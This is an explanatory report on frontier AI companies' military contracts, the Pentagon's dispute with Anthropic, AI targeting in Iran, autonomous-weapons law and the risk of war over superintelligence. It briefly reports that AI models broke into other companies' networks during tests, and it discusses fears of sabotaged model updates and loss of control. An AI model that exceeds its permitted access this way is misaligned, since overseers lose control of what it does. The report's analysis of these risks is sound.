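A contract's ceiling is the most the government may pay, and it can pay far less. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million when OpenAI signed, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). HigherGov's public record of the contract, *HQ08832590012*, still showed about $2 million at the end of March 2026, nine months after OpenAI signed. That is about 1% of the advertised $200 million. OpenAI may be paid for later deals through other contracts, so this may not be its whole military income.

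Even the full $200 million would have been 2% of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time. It would have mattered more to Anthropic, whose revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). But Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $200 million every 26 hours.

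Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. This figure probably understates what government work could be worth to the company. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wouldn't drop two restrictions on military use. The figure may also leave out sales to contractors that use Claude in their own government work. Still, Anthropic took in about $35 billion in the year to September, so a contract that paid $200 million in that year would have been only 0.6% of its revenue.

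### Where a bigger budget would go

Small contracts could lead to larger ones. The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for its new autonomous warfare group in 2027, up from a budget of $225 million in 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. The full 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and command networks and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*.

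The table lists the largest items. The last column is an estimate of who would earn most of the money.

| Item in the 2027 request | Amount | Likely sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and other autonomous or remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | Weapons makers |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Chipmakers, builders and data centre operators |
| Putting AI into military systems and office work | $6.8 billion | AI developers and software contractors |
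| Command and targeting software | $2.3 billion | Defence software companies such as Palantir |
| AI research and development | $2.2 billion | Laboratories, universities and contractors |

Frontier developers mostly sell access to models, so the $6.8 billion item is closest to their business. If Anthropic won all of it, its revenue would rise by about 10% at the third-quarter rate. But part of the item pays for technology that the Pentagon develops itself, and several companies would compete for the rest. A company that also owns data centres, such as Google, might also win some of the infrastructure money.

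Much of this money may never arrive. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) puts $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy, including $14.4 billion for defences against drones, into a special $350 billion package. Congress would have to pass the package separately from the normal defence budget, and its prospects looked poor in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes that they have promised to scrutinise Pentagon contracts closely.

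The Senate's regular defence bill contains $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Pentagon had requested $53.6 billion for its main drone programme.

### Companies that depend on governments

Even the smaller sum would matter a great deal to companies that specialise in military technology. Governments provided a little over half of Palantir's roughly $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025. Anduril makes drones and other weapons, so it sells almost entirely to armed forces and other government agencies. Mint reports that SpaceX, which merged with xAI in 2026, told investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business. xAI, one of the four developers from 2025, therefore now belongs to a company with much more to lose by offending the Pentagon.

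This difference affects who could gain from a war. Suppose a war doubles what governments spend with each of two companies. The first gets 1% of its revenue from governments, so its total revenue would fall if it lost more than about 1% of its other sales because of the war. The second gets more than half its revenue from governments, so its total revenue would rise even if it lost all its other customers. Frontier developers, apart from SpaceX, look much more like the first company.

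A company that relies on one customer also has to adapt to what that customer wants. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) begins its account of how technology companies entered defence contracting with a 1993 Pentagon dinner known as "the Last Supper". William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told about two dozen defence executives that military spending would soon be too low to support all their companies, and a wave of mergers followed. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year, so the Pentagon couldn't reshape it just by buying less.

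### What a company risks by refusing

But the government can also restrict a developer's sales to other customers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for all customers to make sure it complied, and the department later lifted the restrictions. Based on its average revenue that quarter, Anthropic would have lost more than $200 million in two days if an order had stopped all its sales.

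The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". According to Anthropic, this applies only to customers who use Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts. But the company warned in its prospectus that other customers could still delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A developer with almost no military revenue can therefore have a strong financial reason to keep the Pentagon happy.

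It is less clear that military work gets a company lighter regulation. Anthropic already had a Pentagon contract when the dispute began, and it didn't protect the company. But the 2025 agreements give developers regular opportunities to tell officials what AI can do and which dangers to worry about. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. In Khlaaf's view, companies have offered little evidence for their forecasts and have favoured risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race.

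These forecasts would be less risky for a buyer that could check them. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon has enough data to monitor companies' proprietary systems. The arms salesmen whom the Nye Committee investigated in the 1930s had a similar advantage when they told governments what their neighbours were buying. However, developers may be right even though they have an interest in the sale. They see their newest models months before anyone else, and officials who refused to listen to them would be badly informed.

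Working with the military also gives developers knowledge they can't easily get elsewhere. Under the 2025 agreements, the Pentagon could give them test data for military tasks and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, which they can use to learn where their models fail. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to send engineers to work with military units, including in places that support combat. The engineers would learn what commanders need, and the commanders would get used to OpenAI's products.

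By mid-June, less than four months after the president's order, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon could be exaggerating its progress to strengthen its position in the dispute, but it clearly had other suppliers to turn to.

In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to run AI on its classified networks, DW reports. Oracle joined later, and the agreements allow "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. A developer that expects its rivals to accept such terms may conclude that it would lose money and influence by refusing, without stopping any military use. If each developer reasons this way, all of them accept, even if most would have preferred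 stricter terms for everyone.

That reasoning works best if the rivals' models are equally good. If the company that refuses has the best model, the military has to use a weaker one or spend time adapting. A refusal can also make it easier for a rival's staff to demand the same limits.

### Investors and staff

Investors give developers a reason to accept contracts that look small today. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That total is 27 times its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup that spending, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but rose by only 47% in the third. If businesses stopped buying more, a government with a growing AI budget would be a more attractive customer.

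Military sales are unlikely to solve this problem. If Anthropic needed $300 billion a year, the whole $6.8 billion for putting AI into military systems would provide about 2% of it. A developer under this much financial pressure would do better to find more business customers, and would be worse off if it took military work that drove existing ones away.

Employees have sometimes opposed military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company let its contract lapse. In spring 2026 hundreds of Google staff, including many at its AI laboratory DeepMind, signed a letter urging Google's chief executive not to deepen the company's military work, according to Daily AI Bites, which credits the BBC. Google signed the agreement for classified networks days later.

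Losing staff can be expensive. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and takes in more than $6.6 million a year per employee. At that average, 30 people account for about as much revenue as a $200 million contract. One departure would cost the company less than $6.6 million, since colleagues could take over much of the work, but losing a few leading researchers could do more damage than this average would indicate.

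Employees' threats to leave over military work could matter less as AI does more of their work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in September 2026. Engineers still direct and check that work, so the company still needs them. But a company that needed only a few hundred people could more easily choose those who had no objection to military work.

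### How OpenAI and Google loosened their rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules banned any use of its models for "military and warfare". It then removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to harm people or develop weapons. The company said that some national security work fitted its mission, and that it wanted clearer rules because the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. It gave the example of a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to protect widely used software from hackers.

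The DARPA project explains why OpenAI wanted some change, but not why it needed such a broad one, since an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have allowed the project and kept the rest of the ban. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would work with Anduril on defences against drones. When OpenAI won its Pentagon contract in June 2025, a company official told Breaking Defense that its policies still prohibited customers from using its models to develop or use weapons.

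By September 2026 OpenAI was describing the limits in its military agreement more narrowly. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Under those limits, a model could help a commander compare targets if a person made the decision, although a plain reading of the 2023 rules would have barred it from helping with the war at all.

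In 2018, after the protests over Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

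The rivalry they described predated Google's 2018 ban. China had announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. But the technology had since become far more useful, and Google's competitors were changing their rules too. Anthropic had made exceptions in 2024 that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, and Meta had opened its Llama models to American national security agencies.

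Google won its $200 million agreement five months after it changed its principles. In September 2025 it also won a $48 million cloud contract from the Pentagon's logistics agency, according to The American Conservative. The timing suggests that military business was one reason for the change. But the two contracts total less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so military business would be a strange motive unless Google expected much more of it. Fortune (2024) described most of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests, but said the relationship could become huge.

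### Whether profit would lead developers to promote war

Developers have already directed some of their work towards war under paid contracts. The 2025 agreements provide for repeated changes to the models to suit military needs. Two documents obtained by The Intercept suggest that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to make its models refuse fewer military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said the documents were drafts and that the final contract had no such provision.

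Nothing in the contracts or the prospectus suggests that a frontier developer has tried to start a war. A war would probably hurt most of these companies, because they need Taiwan's chip factories and some of them rent or own data centres within reach of missiles. Anthropic's enormous spending commitments would look much worse if a war stopped chip deliveries or made its business customers cut their spending.

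A tense peace could suit developers better than a war. If officials fear that China will overtake the United States, they may spend more on AI and hesitate to restrict the companies that build it. A developer can gain by exaggerating the danger even while hoping that no war breaks out. Such exaggeration seems a more realistic worry than executives who want a war, but it would be harder to prove because the warnings might be accurate.

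The low revenue also doesn't show how much the technology matters in a war. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Claude to help identify targets in Iran, even after the government had banned it. A model that costs the military a few million dollars could affect thousands of strikes, and judging a developer's responsibility by its military income would overlook that effect.

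Developers justify military work by arguing that democracies need the best AI to defend themselves. Anthropic supports all lawful national security uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which it considers today's models too unreliable. The strongest version of the argument is about deterrence. If an authoritarian state had much better AI for cyberattacks or drones, it might expect to win a war that it wouldn't otherwise risk. A company that refused to help the defender would then make war more likely.

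That is a good reason to supply some tools to some governments, but a weaker reason to supply them for every lawful use, because democracies also start wars, and the same model can help repel an invasion or plan one. A Chinese developer could make much the same argument about its country's safety. If both sides accept it, both get better weapons and may be no safer. A company could reduce this danger by favouring work such as missile warning and software security, though better defences can also make a government more willing to attack.

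The argument also favours what developers would gain from doing, which is a reason to look for cases where following it would go against their interests. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business to keep its two restrictions. That is some evidence that it meant them, although the business was less than 1% of its revenue and so easier to give up than a larger share. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on such limits, because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to work on autonomous systems long before they declared their "red lines". Working on autonomous systems can be consistent with refusing to work on fully autonomous weapons, since an autonomous supply truck isn't a weapon. But a company that helps to build the truck's navigation software may have little say over whether the army later mounts weapons on it.

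## How governments turn AI to war and what restrains them

A military can put a general-purpose AI model to a new use by typing a different request. A model that summarises a company's contracts can also summarise intercepted phone calls or compare buildings that an air force might bomb. But before relying on a model for such work, the military has to install it on classified networks, reduce how often it refuses requests and get the supplier to accept broad terms of use.

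### From office software to military system

Anthropic's Claude is the best-documented case, because the company's lawsuits against the government made much of the record public. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, separate safeguards detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy.

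Anthropic loosened these protections for its national security customers. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a dedicated version of Claude, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's monitoring system gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

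The government spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before it cleared the company for top secret work. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. After that, Anthropic can't change the model, switch it off or read what the military asks it. To change how Claude behaves, the company has to train a new model, which must pass the same tests.

Governments have a good reason to want fewer refusals from AI. An agency that fights epidemics may need to ask about germs that a public chatbot won't discuss, so some refusals are mistakes. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

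The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), by Sam Biddle, describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI signed a separate document on 6 February 2026 that appears to accept that version of the contract. OpenAI says that version was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that it was the signed contract, but withdrew the statement hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

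So there is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one. The version OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of the section's text before releasing the document.

Lowering a model's refusal rate could be harmless or dangerous, depending on which refusals disappear. Suppose a model refuses 50 of every 1,000 requests from an air force's planners. Forty-five are harmless requests that sound violent, and five are requests to plan strikes on a crowded market. Retraining that cuts refusals to five per 1,000 would be a great improvement if the model still refused the five about the market. But the rate would also be five per 1,000 if the model helped plan those strikes and refused five harmless requests instead.

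### What the models did in Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article in Adevărul that cites Al Jazeera, reports that they used Claude in the operation. Anthropic later submitted media reports to a court that said it had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the raid. These reports make it likely that Claude played some part, but they don't establish what it did, which could range from translating documents to planning the raid.

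The evidence about Iran is more specific, because the report that The Intercept cites names target identification as one of Claude's tasks. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military acknowledged using AI but said people made the final decisions. Just before the war, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, so using it in Iran didn't necessarily break his order.

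An American strike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in that strike, and he said he didn't know. His answer is consistent with the court record, which shows that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether AI contributed to the deaths.

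A promise that people will make the final decision on each strike can mean less as AI gets faster. Suppose ten officers each work ten hours a day checking proposed targets. If analysts propose 1,000 targets a day, the officers can spend six minutes on each. If AI raises the number to 10,000, they have 36 seconds. A person still approves every strike, but has much less time to notice that a building on the list has become a school. The military could avoid this by hiring more officers or striking fewer targets, but it would lose some of the speed it wanted from AI.

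### How the dispute with Anthropic began

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two refusals. It thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, given how much harm a mistake could do. A better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address, a problem that a more reliable model would make worse. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records of where millions of phones have been, but until recently it had no practical way to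 study each owner's movements.

On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered Pentagon officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to drop its restrictions on Claude's use. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without them.

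Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with the company, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

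### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The courts reached opposite results, partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on buying technology for national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
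| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does it require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

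In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract. The government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it had no such access, the government argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged update. Lin also thought it made little sense for the government to call the company a threat to national security so soon after calling it essential.

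Writing for the D.C. Circuit's majority, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that they didn't matter under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his opinion that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new model through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever. MeriTalk reports that Katsas therefore thought it reasonable to worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

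The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas found that the company was willing and able to enforce its restrictions through training. Both can be right, because a company that can't change an installed model can still train the next one to refuse. But there is little evidence that Anthropic had done this to the military. The majority cited Claude's earlier refusals, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. The Pentagon would also test any new model before relying on it, although no test can cover everything that happens in a war.

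The disagreement about speech is harder to explain by the wording of the laws. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and kept trying to do business with it, the National Law Review reports, which is evidence that the contract mattered most. But according to Michael's memo, the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic's criticism in the press seems to have been at least one reason for the designation, which supports Lin's view.

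Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, argued that nearby words in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage", limit "manipulate" to deliberate deception, and that Congress hadn't meant the law to punish a supplier for openly enforcing its terms. The majority's reading could reach well beyond AI. The National Law Review suggests the government could now designate a software company because it might cut off a customer that doesn't pay.

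The war also made the judges more reluctant to intervene. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a conflict. Courts may therefore be least likely to restrain a government during a war, when its use of AI is heaviest.

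On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to rehear this case too.

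On 20 November Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. His complaint covers much more than the two refusals both courts described.

### The case for each side

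The government's best argument is that people accountable to voters should decide how a country fights, and voters can't remove the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with accountable officials, and that a supplier's power to withhold or alter technology creates a risk even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage anything. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a commander under missile attack might have had to wait for the company's approval.

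Some critics of the AI companies share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who thinks models with few refusals have few safeguards, told The Intercept that she worries about private corporations making decisions in war that are ultimately a state's responsibility.

Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier often knows better than its customer how its product fails. If an engine maker warns that its engine may stall in extreme heat, an air force that ignores the warning puts its own pilots at risk. Amodei similarly presented the restrictions as a judgement about how the models behave, not about how to run military operations. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic later broke into other companies' computer networks during tests, which supports the concern about reliability. Khlaaf cites these incidents as a reason to doubt that the developers can build adequate safeguards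 at all.

A supplier also has reason to want more protection than the word "lawful" in a contract gives it. The government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and much of the evidence is secret. If a company believes the law has a gap, a contract is one of the few ways it can try to close that gap.

Each side could have kept its principle by ending the contract. The government didn't have to accept Anthropic's conditions. Lin agreed that it could choose another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But the designation also stopped other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. By May the Pentagon had eight other suppliers for its classified networks. The government would have a stronger case for restricting other contractors if Anthropic were the only company with a capable model, because its refusal would then amount to a veto.

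### Where company terms give way

Those eight companies, including Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and the startup Reflection, agreed to "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had rejected. Google had already agreed to "all lawful use" in April, in a contract reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

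OpenAI kept its ban on directing autonomous weapons, but what the ban covers depends on the meaning of "direct". When the Pentagon held a contest for software to control autonomous drones, OpenAI joined a bid to turn spoken orders into digital instructions, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). It said it would not handle drone control or target selection. But if a model translates a commander's order and a drone then attacks, the attack still relied on that model. The Intercept argues that the wording of OpenAI's deal ultimately allows any use the government considers legal.

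A military can also avoid a supplier's conditions by using an open-weight model, such as one of Reflection's, which it can download, run on its own computers and retrain to refuse less. This removes much of the government's worry about depending on a supplier, because nobody can withdraw a model the military already has. It also leaves the supplier with almost no way to enforce its terms. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

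Fully autonomous weapons may not need a frontier model. In August 2026, The New York Times described fully autonomous drones that ran machine learning software on Nvidia chips, according to The Intercept. A small program that recognises tanks can be enough to guide a drone. Anthropic's refusal keeps Claude out of such weapons but can't stop anyone from building them.

Laws on military AI could set limits that apply to every supplier, but Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing any. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

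### The Pentagon's own rule

The main American policy on fully autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone could exercise that judgement by choosing the area, time and type of target, then letting the weapon find and attack targets by itself. The directive therefore doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though people often describe it that way.

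The 2023 version requires senior officials to review most new fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They must check that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions and that operators can understand and control it. These checks can catch serious faults, but the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military urgently needs a weapon, which is most likely to happen during a war.

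The directive covers weapons but not most of the software that informs their use. If Claude suggests a target and an officer sends a piloted aircraft to bomb it, the strike involves no autonomous weapon, even if the officer accepts nearly every suggestion. The directive is also a policy, not a law, so the department can change it without asking Congress. The Brennan Center argues that secrecy makes military AI difficult for the public and Congress to examine, so outsiders might not know whether officials were following the directive closely.

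### The laws of war

International humanitarian law, the law that governs fighting, applies to AI as it does to any other means of war. Attackers have to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Bombing a school because of a software error could violate this law even without a new treaty.

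These rules are difficult to apply to a weapon that chooses its own targets. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Suppose a commander launches a drone to search a valley for two hours and attack any tank it finds. The road is empty at launch, but an hour later the drone finds a tank with refugees walking past it. The drone may correctly identify the tank, but someone still has to judge whether destroying it is worth the likely deaths, and the commander can't make that judgement about people who weren't there at launch. A shorter search over a smaller area would reduce the problem.

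AI could also help soldiers obey the law by detecting a hospital that a tired analyst missed or calculating which weapon would do less damage around the target. Whether it does depends on how commanders use it. The Intercept has reported that the Pentagon cut its civilian protection staff while bringing in AI assessments. Adding AI as an extra check could save lives, but replacing experienced staff with it removes people who might have questioned its assessments.

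Legal responsibility is also a weak restraint. Courts can hold a commander responsible for an unlawful attack, but to convict someone of a war crime they usually need proof of what that person intended or knew. An officer who relied on an AI system that had passed its tests may not have foreseen its mistake, and the engineers who built it may never have known about the attack. Many people could then have contributed to the deaths without any of them being convicted.

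### China and other countries

China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that war was moving towards "intelligentised" fighting, its term for warfare shaped by AI. Its researchers' work includes the military intelligence tool based on Llama. In 2025 Reuters reported that Norinco, the state-owned arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that used AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and could drive itself on support missions. Research papers and exhibitions are good evidence of what China's military wants, but weaker evidence of what its units use. Chinese companies are also much less likely than Anthropic to make a dispute with the military public by going to court.

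Israel's use of AI in Gaza is better documented. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify people as militants and said such systems were only tools for analysts. If the officers' account is right, a person still approved each strike, but spent even less time on it than the 36 seconds in the earlier example.

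Radio jamming has pushed both armies in the war in Ukraine towards autonomy. It cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, often just before the drone reaches its target. Software that can follow the target after the link fails makes the drone much more likely to hit it. At first a person still chooses the target, but an army that trusts the software to finish an attack may later let it choose the target too, especially if the enemy jams the whole flight.

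### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed fully autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Governments agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument but did not agree that it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A group of government experts will recommend whether to make it binding.

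That is some progress, because the experts had already agreed on elements of possible rules and governments have now told them to draft an instrument. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

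The convention works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, including one whose army expects to benefit from autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it described such weapons very narrowly. Their features included being impossible to switch off, which few armies would want. A ban based on this definition would not cover a drone that chose and killed its own targets but had an off switch.

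Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China didn't join either treaty. A similar ban on autonomous weapons might make them harder to buy and more embarrassing to use, but it would not bind the countries that build the most advanced ones. Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers under the 1980 convention before any army had used them widely. Armies could give those up fairly easily because they had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier, but an army under constant jamming would find it much harder to give up autonomy.

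A treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could allow a drone that once needed a person's approval to attack without it. Inspectors would need access to the code or to reliable records of each attack, and few armies would willingly show either to a rival.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

The United States and China both accept one very narrow restraint, which is that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. At least four of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have said this. The United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment in 2022, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the principle in November 2024. Leaders have an interest in keeping this promise, because a machine that could launch missiles by itself would take away their own power.

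These are political statements, not treaties. Outsiders cannot check them without access to a government's command systems, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. A leader who feared a surprise attack might also want missiles to launch automatically if the enemy killed everyone with the authority to give the order. The promise is therefore least reliable when a government doubts that its leaders would survive long enough to retaliate.

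A human who controls the decision to use nuclear weapons may still rely on machines for information about what is happening. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. The 2022 commitment covers actions critical to informing a decision, but the statement by China and the United States mentions only the decision itself. A president could keep that promise while deciding alone, with a few minutes to act and only an AI's summary to go on. Models that gave conflicting nuclear advice when asked the same question would be a poor substitute for an officer like Petrov.

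## How a race to superintelligence could start a war between states

Even a government that let only people decide to launch its nuclear weapons could start a war over AI. If it expected a rival to build a superintelligence and gain a decisive strategic advantage, it might attack while it still had a chance. This would be a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. It could happen even if nobody was close to building a superintelligence, if the government's leaders believed a rival was.

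Rendall and colleagues identify three risks of a race between the United States and China: the United States might lose, people might lose control of whatever the winner builds, and the race might lead to war. A government that fears losing has a reason to spend less time on safety, and it may also have a reason to attack.

### Why a state might strike first

Such a state's greatest fear is that its rival will use powerful AI to threaten its survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls "trampling". China's leaders would expect trampling only if they thought that AI could provide a decisive advantage, that the United States would gain that advantage, and that the United States would use it against them.

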